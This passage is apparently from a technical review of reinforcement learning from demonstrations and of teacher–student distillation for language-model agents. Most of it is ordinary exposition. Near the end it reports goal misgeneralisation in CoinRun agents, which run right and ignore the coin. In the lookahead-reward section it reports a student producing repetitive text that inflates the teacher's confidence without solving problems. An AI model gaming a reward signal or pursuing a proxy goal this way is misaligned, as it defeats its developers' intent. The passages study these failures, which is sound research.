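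DQfD eventually beat the best demonstration in 14 games and the worst in 29, whereas a policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations did worse than the demonstrator in every game. Some of those 14 wins were over weak demonstrations. In Breakout and Pong, for example, the human was much worse than the DQN agent.

Without the margin loss, DQfD started with a much lower score on both Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss hurt early performance nearly as much. In the hardest exploration games, prioritised replay sampled the demonstrations more often as training went on, perhaps because they became more useful as the agent reached new screens.

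### Learning from poor demonstrations

The margin loss treats every demonstrated action as the best one, even after the agent has evidence to the contrary. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) built a small grid world with two routes to a goal and demonstrated only the longer one. After pre-training, DQfD and their own method, Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), both took the longer route. With practice, NAC found the shorter one, but DQfD did not.

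NAC has no imitation loss. Like CQL's penalty, it uses a smooth maximum, here as the value of a state:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

In this formula, α controls how smooth the maximum is. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards its target. The main part of NAC's update moves the difference Q(s, a) − V(s), so raising the estimate for a recorded action lowers the estimates for the others. With three equally rated actions, an update that would raise the recorded action's estimate by 0.3 in ordinary Q-learning instead raises it by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each. If the recorded action turns out worse than its estimate, all three changes reverse. A second part of the update keeps V(s) close to its own target.

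Gao and colleagues also tested NAC on a driving game, with demonstrations from a trained agent that deliberately took its lowest-rated action 30% of the time. Cloning suffered most from these bad actions and DQfD somewhat less, while NAC performed best. The results were similar when 50% or 80% of the actions were bad. With recordings of three non-expert human players, DQfD was better at first, but NAC soon overtook it. NAC's advantage was smaller when demonstrations were scarce, and with 10,000 transitions it was about level with the methods that imitate.

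### Hard-exploration games

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) kept the margin loss but applied it only to the best expert episode. It skipped pre-training, and every batch combined 25% expert data with 75% data from 128 copies of the agent playing at once.

They also raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be several hundred steps apart, and a reward 300 steps ahead keeps 74% of its value at 0.999 but only 5% at 0.99. To keep training stable, they compressed the scale of the values. They also penalised updates that changed the estimate for the next state, and performance often collapsed without this penalty.

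With a slightly larger network than usual, the agent matched or beat an average human on 40 of 42 games and the best expert episode on 34. It was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. On Pitfall!, where earlier agents had scored about zero, it averaged 3,997 points, compared with 6,464 for an average human. The larger network, the extra computing power and the new discount factor all contributed to the improvement over DQfD, so it cannot be attributed to the new mixture alone.

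In tests on six games, removing the demonstrations severely reduced performance where rewards were rare. On Seaquest, where random actions explore well, the agent did at least as well without them. Removing only the margin loss made little difference in any of the six games. The demonstrations therefore seem to have helped mainly by providing examples of rewards, which the agent could learn from through Q-learning without imitating the expert.

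### Taking half of each batch from prior data

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) dropped both pre-training and imitation. Its method, RLPD, starts with an untrained network and takes half of every batch from prior data and half from the agent's own experience. The same proportion closed the gap between the passive and active agents in the tandem experiments.

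A fixed share matters most when there is a lot of prior data. If a developer loads a million old transitions into an ordinary buffer, the agent's first 10,000 steps make up only 1% of the samples. In a test with a lot of data from a mediocre walking policy, loading the data this way gave the agent a good start but limited its later improvement. RLPD learned quickly and kept improving. Its results depended little on the exact share, though 50% was the best compromise.

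RLPD controls extrapolation error with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network. With this in place, no estimate can be larger than the overall size of the output weights:

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

This limits how badly the network can overrate an unseen action, but does not discourage the agent from trying it. RLPD also trains ten Q-functions and makes many updates per step.

RLPD, a method from Ball and colleagues, matched or beat the best earlier methods across 21 tasks, and scored 2.5 times as high on opening a door with a simulated hand. It was the first method to solve all six standard mazes for a four-legged robot, and did so in less than a third of the steps allowed to earlier methods, although the prior data contained only suboptimal trajectories. On the hand tasks, it beat earlier results with 22 human demonstrations, but made no progress with so few when it was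 run without layer normalisation.

*SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) argues that sampling at random within each half of the batch wastes updates on redundant transitions, and instead selects transitions likely to improve the current policy.

### Letting a guide play the opening

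Prior knowledge may also come as a policy, without a dataset. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a guide policy plays the first h steps of each episode and the learner plays the rest. The value of h starts close to the full horizon and decreases whenever the combined policy performs well enough, until the learner plays the whole episode.

Suppose the guide goes forward nine times in the corridor and the learner then acts at random in the tenth state. The learner finds the reward in two episodes on average. The guide then hands over in the ninth state, where the learner again acts at random but has already learned which action to take in the tenth. Working back to the first state this way takes about 20 episodes, whereas a random agent needs 1,024 on average to reach the reward once.

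The same process works with a flawed guide. With the noisy expert that exits by mistake 10% of the time in each state, it takes about 34 episodes, and the finished learner still earns 1.

Uchendu and colleagues proved that a suitable guide reduces the worst-case time for ε-greedy exploration from exponential in the horizon to polynomial. The guide must visit each state at least 1/C times as often as an optimal policy does, for some finite C. This condition is weaker than the usual coverage requirement for offline learning because the guide does not have to choose the right actions in the states it visits.

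They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to lift any object from a table. The guide was a policy cloned from the demonstrations, and the learner used QT-Opt, a Q-learning method for robots. For comparison, they also ran QT-Opt with the demonstrations loaded into its buffer.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | QT-Opt, demonstrations in buffer | QT-Opt with a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 0% | 91% |
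| 200 | 23% | 92% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 92% | 93% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 93% | 95% |

The guide made a large difference only with 20 demonstrations. When the arm had to lift a particular object, the guided learner succeeded 52–55% of the time at every dataset size, compared with 15–44% for QT-Opt alone. Choosing the handover point at random worked about as well in the end, which suggests that reaching good states matters more than the order in which the learner masters them.

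A guide can also hinder learning. With the full dataset for a door-opening task, adding a guide lowered IQL's average score from 50 to 29, though results varied widely between runs. A guide that stands still in a maze would slow learning until the agent takes over control.

### Why both kinds of data need weaker assumptions

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) introduced Hybrid Q-learning (Hy-Q) in *Hybrid RL*, with a theoretical account of what each kind of data contributes. The agent repeatedly runs its current greedy policy to collect data, then refits its Q-function to the prior data and everything it has collected. The prior data remain a large share of the training data throughout, to prevent forgetting. Hy-Q has no exploration bonus and no penalty on unseen actions.

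The argument compares the greedy policy with any good policy that the prior data cover. Let V̂ be the Q-function's highest estimate at the start of an episode. Then:

good policy's return − greedy policy's return = (good policy's return − V̂) + (V̂ − greedy policy's return)

The first bracket is positive if the agent underrates the good policy. It is at most the total Bellman error along that policy's path, where the Bellman error is the gap between an estimate and its average one-step target. Fitting the prior data keeps this total small. The second bracket is positive if the agent overrates its own policy. It is bounded in the same way by the errors along the agent's own path, which show up in the agent's own data.

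The corridor agent that rated "exit" at 1.2 in state 6 had no Bellman error on the expert's data, but it expected 1.2 and earned 0.1. The first bracket is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the second is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, which add up to the 0.9 that it lost. A single exit in state 6 gives Hy-Q the transition it needs to correct the estimate.

In each round, if the errors on the agent's own path are small, its policy is about as good as the best covered policy. Otherwise, the new data reveal an error that the old data did not. This can happen only a limited number of times if the problem has low bilinear rank, a measure of how many distinct kinds of error are possible.

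An offline learner needs either data that cover every policy it might choose or some form of pessimism, which is often hard to compute or requires stronger assumptions about the model class. An online learner has to find the states a good policy visits on its own, and the general methods with guarantees rely on optimism, which is also hard to compute. Hy-Q needs coverage of only one good policy and an ordinary regression routine.

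It still needs low bilinear rank and Bellman completeness. Bellman completeness requires that the one-step targets computed from any Q-function in the class also form a function in the class, which is stricter than realizability. The advantage is mainly computational. Song and colleagues cite a 2021 result that, in the worst case, offline data do not reduce the number of samples needed in tabular problems.

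On a 100-step "combination lock" with ten actions per step, where one wrong action rules out the best reward, Hy-Q needed five to ten times fewer samples than the best online method, even counting the prior data. On Montezuma's Revenge, the prior data were 100,000 transitions, some from a trained agent and some from random play. When half were random, Hy-Q was the only method that did well, while DQfD and behavior cloning failed. Hy-Q also needed less than a tenth as many online steps as RND. However, the trained agent had learned with RND, and the comparison doesn't count the steps used to train it.

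### Faster learning and the demonstrator's ceiling

All these methods can surpass the demonstrator because they learn from rewards, but they differ in how closely they tie the agent to the prior behaviour.

| Method | Why it can learn faster | What may hold it near the demonstrator's level |
|---|---|---|
| DQfD | It plays competently from its first step | The margin loss on every demonstration |
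| NAC | It plays competently from its first step | Little, since it trains only on its own data after pre-training |
| Pohlen and colleagues' agent | Every batch includes expert data | The margin loss, but only on one episode |
| RLPD | Every batch includes prior data, and it makes many updates per step | No direct constraint |
| Jump-Start | It starts exploring close to the reward | A guide that misses important states |
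| Hy-Q | Prior data cover a good path and its own data correct errors | No direct constraint |

The two margin-loss methods show that the size of the constraint matters. But the tests used different tasks and demonstrators, so their results cannot be used to rank all six methods.

### The drop when online training begins

Another approach is to train a policy and Q-function with an offline method such as CQL, then continue training online. The agent's performance often drops before it improves. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish "unlearning", a drop from which the agent may recover, from "forgetting", which destroys the benefit of pre-training. When they discarded the offline data on a simulated kitchen task, CQL and IQL fell to nearly 0% success and never recovered. Cal-QL, a version of CQL designed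 for later online training, recovered but then hardly improved on its starting level.

They trace the drop to low estimates outside the data. Suppose an agent correctly values an action at 0.9, but the action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state where CQL has pushed every estimate down to 0.2. With no immediate reward, no discounting and a learning rate of 1, the first online update lowers the action's estimated value to 0.2 as well. Further updates spread the error to earlier states, and the agent may abandon a good route before the Q-function is corrected.

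Keeping the offline data in training prevents the worst of this but slows later progress. In three environments, RLPD learned faster from scratch than a pre-trained Cal-QL agent that kept its offline data. *ANCHOR* (2026) found a similar trade-off with CQL across four tasks. Removing the offline data could cause an early drop in performance, while keeping the conservative penalty could lower final performance.

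Zhou and colleagues let the frozen pre-trained policy act for 5,000 steps, put those transitions in a new buffer, and then train with an ordinary online method. This warm-up avoided forgetting without any of the old data, and the agent learned faster than agents that kept that data. But a warm-up may not always be enough. *SMAC* (2026) also starts online training with data from the offline policy, but found that ordinary pre-trained agents quickly lost what they had learned. Larger datasets with better coverage did not solve the problem, even when they were sufficient for learning an optimal policy.

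The drop is often temporary. In 24 runs of a method that uses a learned world model, *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a median recovery time of 12,000 steps and a maximum of 38,000. That may still be too long for a real robot, and the paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback. Some methods avoid the drop. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) reports an agent that kept its performance at the switch and improved immediately in simulated robot-arm tests, although most of the methods it was compared with also ended near perfect performance.

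Cloning during online training can cause a different failure. Many recent agents include a generative policy that imitates the offline data. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that once those data are gone, continued cloning copies the agent's own narrow recent behaviour, so its actions become less varied and the Q-function gets less useful data. Freezing the pre-trained policy improved three algorithms across seven groups of simulated tasks.

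Pre-training the Q-function may not be worthwhile. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on six robot-arm tasks. The agents started with the same cloned policy but had either a pre-trained or a random Q-function. Pre-training brought little or no benefit and sometimes slowed learning. The pre-trained Q-function had learned how valuable each action was if the cloned policy then finished the episode, but the agent needed the actions' values under a better policy. Three ways of maximising value offline did not close the gap.

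However, a random Q-function can ruin a trained policy through its poor estimates, as happened when Uchendu and colleagues paired the two. Dong and colleagues probably avoided this because the algorithm they used never adjusts the cloned policy to suit the Q-function. Instead, it learns small changes to the policy's suggested actions and picks the candidate with the highest estimated value.

Dong and colleagues improved performance by 26% on average over ordinary Q-function pre-training by collecting more varied data before fine-tuning. They trained several policies on the same demonstrations, ran each in the environment and trained the Q-function on all of the resulting transitions. Because the policies made different choices in similar states, the Q-function could learn to compare those choices. However, no approach works best in every case. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*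 chooses between algorithms by using part of the online budget to test which pre-trained policies improve most.

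## Does the source of trajectories matter in the same way for language-model agents?

Developers mostly train language-model agents as policies, not as Q-functions. The network gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the agent samples its actions from those probabilities without estimating the actions' returns. The choice between expert data and the agent's own experience therefore matters mainly because it determines whether the agent trains on states the expert reached or states it reached itself.

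A language-model agent's state is everything in its context so far, including the task, its earlier reasoning and actions, and the output of any tools it has used. If it opens the wrong file on turn 3, the mistake is still in its state on turn 30. An early error can therefore take the agent away from the states the expert visits, as it does for a cloned driving policy. The expert here is usually a stronger language model, called the teacher, and the learner is called the student.

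### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Supervised fine-tuning is a form of behaviour cloning, because it trains the student to reproduce the teacher's recorded runs token by token. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards trains on the student's own runs and makes the actions in successful runs more likely. On-policy distillation also trains on the student's own runs, but its feedback comes from the teacher's probabilities for each token.

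| Method | Who visits the states | Source of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The teacher | The teacher's actions |
| Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards | The student | The final result of each run |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's token probabilities |
| DAgger-style training | The student and teacher, taking turns | The teacher's actions |

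*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that on-policy distillation follows the same principle as interactive imitation learning, so it is closely related to DAgger. One difference is that a DAgger teacher writes the whole action, whereas a distillation teacher judges each token after the student has begun the action.

### DAgger for software repair

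Li and colleagues use a weighted coin flip to decide whether the student or the teacher model acts at each turn. They tested this method on software repair, with Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters as students and a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. They trained on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with tests that check each repair. Training consisted of five rounds of 512 runs. The teacher took every turn in the first round, about 80% of turns in the second and about 60% in the last three.

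They also tried a version modelled on AggreVaTe, in which the student acts for up to 40 turns and the teacher finishes the run. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 similar tasks, 466 of which worked on their system. The table shows the share of tasks each student solved.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
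| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These scores compare ways of training small models and do not show what leading models can do.

With 466 tasks, the difference between two of the trained students' scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so the DAgger-style method's leads over on-policy distillation (3.9 points at 4B and 3.6 at 8B) could easily be due to chance. Its 6.4-point lead over fine-tuning at 8B is more convincing. On a second test of 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, it beat distillation by one task at 4B and three at 8B. It came first at both sizes on both tests, which is better evidence than any single gap.

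The training data also differed. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, used only 293 tasks, so its low scores are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Fine-tuning used 684 successful teacher runs, while the DAgger-style method collected 2,560 runs before filtering. When Li and colleagues matched the number of samples for 4B-parameter models, the DAgger-style student reached 26% on 100 SWE-bench tasks, while the fine-tuned student peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

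The 4B students' token probabilities give more direct evidence of policy-induced shift. The researchers let each student act alone on 100 tasks and measured how far its probabilities were from the teacher's in the states it reached. They used reverse KL, which is zero when the two models agree exactly. For fine-tuning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued on the teacher's states. For the DAgger-style and AggreVaTe-style methods, it stayed near 0.10.

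Even so, training only on states the student reached by itself worked less well than mixing in the teacher's turns. The teacher took most of the turns in DAgger-style training, while the student took all of them in on-policy distillation. After about 3,000 samples, the DAgger-style student solved 20% of the 100 SWE-bench tasks and the distilled student 13%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to weak students' early runs, which often fail before reaching a state where the teacher's feedback is useful.

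Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified the 4B students' failures. The untrained student submitted a repair for only 52% of tasks, compared with about 98% after fine-tuning, distillation or DAgger-style training. Part of the improvement therefore came from submitting a repair at all. Syntax or runtime errors were the main problem in 20.3% of the fine-tuned student's unsuccessful submissions (about 71 tasks) and 15.9% of the DAgger-style student's (about 52). Among runs with no submission, repetitive loops accounted for 44% of the distilled student's failures and 23% of the DAgger-style student's, but there were only about seven and ten such runs.

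Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had already tried letting the student start each run and the expert finish it, taking over at a random point in the first 30 turns. They kept only runs that passed the tests and trained only on the expert's part. This raised the SWE-bench Verified score over ordinary imitation by a relative 14% for a 7B student and 13% for a 32B student. Training on the student's own successful runs could make the student considerably worse. Some of those runs included long stretches of reading files over and over, and the training reinforced that habit.

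### Forward and reverse KL

Comparisons between fine-tuning and on-policy distillation usually change the loss as well as the source of the states. Both losses are based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If T is the teacher's probability for a token and S is the student's:

forward KL = the sum, over all tokens, of T × log(T / S)

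reverse KL = the sum, over all tokens, of S × log(S / T)

Fine-tuning on the teacher's tokens amounts to a sampled version of forward KL, while on-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL.

Suppose the next token must be "read" or "test". The teacher gives each a probability of 50%, but the student gives "read" 99% and "test" 1%. Using natural logarithms:

forward KL = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

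reverse KL = 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

Forward KL is higher because it weights each token by the teacher's probability, and the teacher chooses "test" half the time. Reverse KL gives little weight to a token that the student almost never chooses. Swapping the two models' probabilities swaps the two results, because the student now often chooses a token that the teacher avoids.

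The direction also affects how quickly the student learns. In the original example, one small training step on forward KL raises the network's score for "test" about 11 times as much as the same step on reverse KL.

### A controlled comparison

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, 2026) separately varied the source of the runs, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. They trained student models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. In the main experiments, which used the 1-billion-parameter student, the best average accuracy was 72% with the student's own runs and 73% with the teacher's.

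The loss mattered more than the source of the runs. Average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% with forward KL, for both sources and both learning rates, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. The learning rate had much more influence than the source on whether the model kept its earlier abilities, although on-policy training has a reputation for protecting them. Scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, whichever model produced the runs.

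The mathematics helps to explain why forward KL is less sensitive to the source. Its gradient with respect to the student's score for a token is S − T, which is always between −1 and 1. A small change in the states therefore causes only a small change in the update, provided the network itself responds smoothly. For reverse KL the gradient is:

S × [ log(S / T) − reverse KL ]

A token's contribution to the reverse KL is close to zero when the student gives the token almost no probability, even if the teacher often uses it. The contribution can become very large when the student uses a token that has almost no probability under the teacher. Reverse KL training therefore depends more on which states the data contain, and it worked better with the student's own states.

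The source did matter on harder problems. Student models were trained on one set of arithmetic puzzles, then tested on harder ones with four numbers each. Those trained on their own runs scored 10–15% higher, with either direction of KL. However, this advantage did not reliably persist after further reinforcement learning.

Piskorz and colleagues provide good evidence that the student's own runs are not always worth the extra resources they require. But their teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens and involved no tools, so mistakes had few chances to compound. In a test with mathematical answers averaging 622 tokens, using the student's own runs with reverse KL gave the best result, though each condition was trained only once.

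The loss is unlikely to explain why the DAgger-style method beat fine-tuning in Li and colleagues' tests, because both methods train on the teacher's written actions. But the methods also used different learning rates and filtering, so the states they trained on may not explain the whole gap. The students' size may matter too, since the theory of limited learners suggests that interaction helps most when a student can't represent the teacher's policy.

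### Who wrote the history, and who began the action?

In training data for an agent that acts over many turns, the student may have produced the history before the current turn, the first part of the current action, both, or neither. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) tested all four combinations with the same loss and the same number of examples. The teacher was a copy of the student that also received written guidance about the task.

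They trained three models with 8 billion or 14 billion parameters in four environments: answering questions with tools, office work, household tasks described in text, and online shopping. Averaging their 12 results for each combination gives:

| Who produced the history | Who began the action | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 75.0% |
| Student | Teacher | 77.1% |
| Teacher | Student | 74.6% |
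| Student | Student | 68.9% |

Pairing the student's history with the teacher's action, the combination closest to DAgger, gave the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 cases. Taking both from the student gave the lowest in all 12.

At least 83% of the sampled student histories contained an uncorrected mistake, compared with at most 19% of the teacher histories, so the teacher had many more chances to demonstrate a recovery in the student histories. When the researchers restarted trained 14B agents from faulty histories, the DAgger-like agent corrected the mistake and completed the task most often.

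The teacher was less helpful when it had to finish an action that the student had begun. With the 8B model, 80% of the teacher's actions were appropriate when it started from scratch, compared with 56% when it had to keep the student's reasoning and half of the student's command.

Data produced entirely by the student still had some value. With the 14B model, an equal mixture of all four combinations beat the DAgger-like data alone by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Using more of the teacher's data early and more of the student's later improved the mixture further.

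These results conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that on-policy distillation did slightly better than fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues isolate the effect of the data's source more cleanly, but their teacher was a better-informed copy of the student, and a separate, larger teacher may respond differently to the student's mistakes.

*Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a combination similar to the best one in the table. The paper argues that inserting teacher turns, as in DAgger, changes the run the student would have produced. The student therefore completes the run alone, and the teacher then writes one alternative to each of the student's steps.

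### Why a teacher's labels get worse

The DAgger guarantee assumes that the expert's labels remain useful in every state the learner reaches. A language-model teacher may not meet this assumption, because it predicts what comes next in text that may already contain the student's errors.

In one experiment, Piskorz and colleagues instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish and used it to train students. Most students switched to Spanish, but those trained with reverse KL on their own English runs largely kept to English. The researchers attribute this to the teacher still assigning a high probability to English after an English beginning. A teacher may likewise assign a high probability to the next step of a faulty argument.

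*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou et al., 2026) describes a second problem. As the student's text gets longer and less like the teacher's own, the teacher's next-token predictions become less certain. If the teacher gives two candidates probabilities of 90% and 10%, the logarithms of those probabilities differ by 2.2. At 55% and 45%, they differ by only 0.2, so the feedback hardly distinguishes between the candidates. Training may then reinforce the tokens the student was already most likely to choose, which takes it further from text the teacher can assess reliably.

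Several 2026 studies measured this by having the teacher finish an answer that a student had started. In *O²PD*, a teacher that solved 85.8% of a set of mathematical problems alone became less accurate as the student's part grew longer. The student, which solved 73.8% alone, improved when it continued from the teacher's work. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that the teacher's accuracy fell markedly when the student's original answer was wrong.

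*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a student that imitated the teacher perfectly from some point onward would be exactly as accurate as the teacher is from that point. If the teacher can rarely recover, even perfect imitation will not teach the student to recover. In terms of the DAgger bound, recoverability (μ) is poor because a mistake remains costly even after the teacher takes over.

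One solution, used in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, is to train on the student's whole answer when the student succeeds but only on an early part when it fails. Another is to improve the teacher. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) argues that a teacher that can solve problems from scratch can't necessarily guide a student from the middle of a faulty attempt. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) therefore first trains the teacher to complete students' partial answers, rewarding it for reaching the correct result.

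### Replaying the teacher's histories

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, avoid faulty histories by using recorded teacher runs. Their method, ReOPD, works as follows:

1. It picks a step from a recorded run and gives the student the history up to that point.
2. The student writes its own action.
3. The training compares the two models' probabilities for each token of that action.
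4. Nothing carries out the action, so training needs no tools or live environment.

This pairs a teacher's history with an action written by the student. The method samples early steps more often, where the student is more likely to have followed the same path as the teacher. In the main experiments, each step was 60% as likely to be chosen as the one before, so about 78% of the examples from a long run came from its first three steps.

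On six mathematics benchmarks, a 4B student averaged 55.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 57.2% with ReOPD. With a different teacher, the averages were 51.0% and 53.7%. On search tasks the two methods were nearly equal, at 40.5% and 40.6% with the first teacher. ReOPD was at least four times faster per run, and the student's training involved no tool calls.

With the first teacher, a student fine-tuned on the teacher's runs scored only 46.1% on the mathematics benchmarks. ReOPD scored 11 points higher even though it also used teacher histories, so a student can gain a great deal without producing the histories itself. The gain over fine-tuning must come from other differences, such as training on the student's own actions or using the teacher's full probabilities.

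### Rewarding text that the teacher can follow

Liu and colleagues keep the student's own runs but add a lookahead reward. Where the student is uncertain, their method compares several candidates for the next token and favours those that would make the teacher more confident about the token after it. This is meant to keep the student's text within the range where the teacher's feedback is informative.

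This raised a 7B student's average across six mathematics and coding benchmarks to 48.35%, 2.57 points above on-policy distillation. A version of the same model trained with outcome rewards averaged higher, at 50.22%, but did worse on the coding benchmark.

The benefit of the lookahead reward depended on the length of the answers. With a 1.5B student and a training limit of 39,000 tokens, the reward added 4.92 points on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, but with a limit of 3,000 tokens it lowered scores on all three AIME competitions tested. A very large reward weight also did harm, because the student began to produce repetitive text that raised the teacher's confidence without solving the problem.

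### Following the teacher only when it helps the student

A teacher's good suggestion may not help a student model that cannot continue correctly from it. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) took 512 answers by a 1.7B-parameter student and found the token in each where the student disagreed most with its teacher. They replaced that token with the teacher's first choice and let the student finish the answer. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%.

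Their method, AOPD, weights each of the teacher's suggestions by its advantage:

advantage of a in state s = Q^S(s, a) − V^S(s)

Here Q^S is the Q-function of the student's own policy, and V^S is its average over the actions the student might choose. AOPD makes a suggestion more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. AOPD assumes that the student will continue, rather than the expert as in AggreVaTe.

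AOPD estimates the weighted objective from the final rewards of the student's ordinary runs and the ratio of the teacher's token probabilities to the student's. It does not train a separate Q-function or require additional runs, but unlike ordinary distillation, it needs a reward.

With the 1.7B student and a separate 4B teacher, AOPD solved 78.4% of held-out problems from the training collection, compared with 73.2% for the better version of on-policy distillation. On AIME 2024, the scores were 35.0% and 32.6%, a small gap for a test with 30 problems. On-policy distillation scored slightly higher on another mathematics competition and on a test covering seven programming languages. When the teacher was an 8B student with access to extra information such as the solution, AOPD led by much more on AIME 2024, with 52.1% to 41.7%.

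## Which deployment failures remain when the agent was trained on its own states?

An agent that trains on the states it reaches itself can learn to recover from its own mistakes, which reduces policy-induced shift. But those states all come from the training environment. If a cue accompanies the reward throughout training, the agent may learn to follow the cue and then fail when the environment changes. Collecting these states also means letting an unfinished policy act, which is dangerous if nobody can undo its mistakes.

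### A brake light that predicts braking

Some misleading cues come from the expert's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy cloned from images that include the dashboard may learn to brake because the light is on and ignore a pedestrian in the road.

Suppose the driver brakes once every 200 steps, for 20 steps at a time. A policy that brakes exactly when the brake light is already on matches the driver on 198 of the 200 steps, missing only the steps where the driver starts or stops braking. When this policy drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes.

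De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the learner's input in two control tasks and three Atari games. All the cloned policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input improved the predictions but made the play worse. The paper also cites a driving test in which a policy that received the car's recent path averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for a policy without it, though results varied widely between runs.

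The light predicts braking only while the expert drives. If the learner approaches a pedestrian with the light off, an interactive expert will label that state "brake", so DAgger can correct this kind of confusion. It may need many labels, though, because most of the states the expert labels do not help distinguish the cue from the cause.

De Haan and colleagues therefore search for the cause directly. They train one network, f, on inputs with some parts hidden at random:

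π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of input variables, and G is a list of ones and zeros that shows which variables the network may use. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item. One network thus contains a policy for every possible choice of variables. There are two ways to find out which choice is right:

- With an interactive expert, the method runs a mixture of these policies, picks out the states where they disagree most and asks for labels only there. It then favours the choices of variables that best predict those labels.
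- With rewards but no expert, it runs the policies in the environment and favours the choices that earn the highest returns.

After tens of episodes on the control tasks MountainCar and Hopper, the reward version performed nearly as well as a policy without the misleading input. The expert version closed part of the gap and beat DAgger with far fewer labels. DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On Atari, only the reward version worked, perhaps because agreement with the expert predicts the score imperfectly.

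Both versions work best when each input variable describes a separate feature of the scene. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's variables together, the return after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also points out that these tests used simplified environments with a deliberately added misleading variable. Its own method targets policies that copy the previous action and needs no access to the environment during training. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, identify misleading variables by changing the system's starting state, without querying the expert. They tested this on two simple control tasks.

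### The coin at the end of the level

A cue can also stay reliable throughout training no matter how the agent behaves. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places.

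The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue the wrong goal. The agents had trained entirely on their own experience, so a lack of on-policy data cannot explain the failure. "Go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level, so more practice on those levels would not have distinguished the two goals.

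Goal generalisation improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more variation improved it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and reported that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

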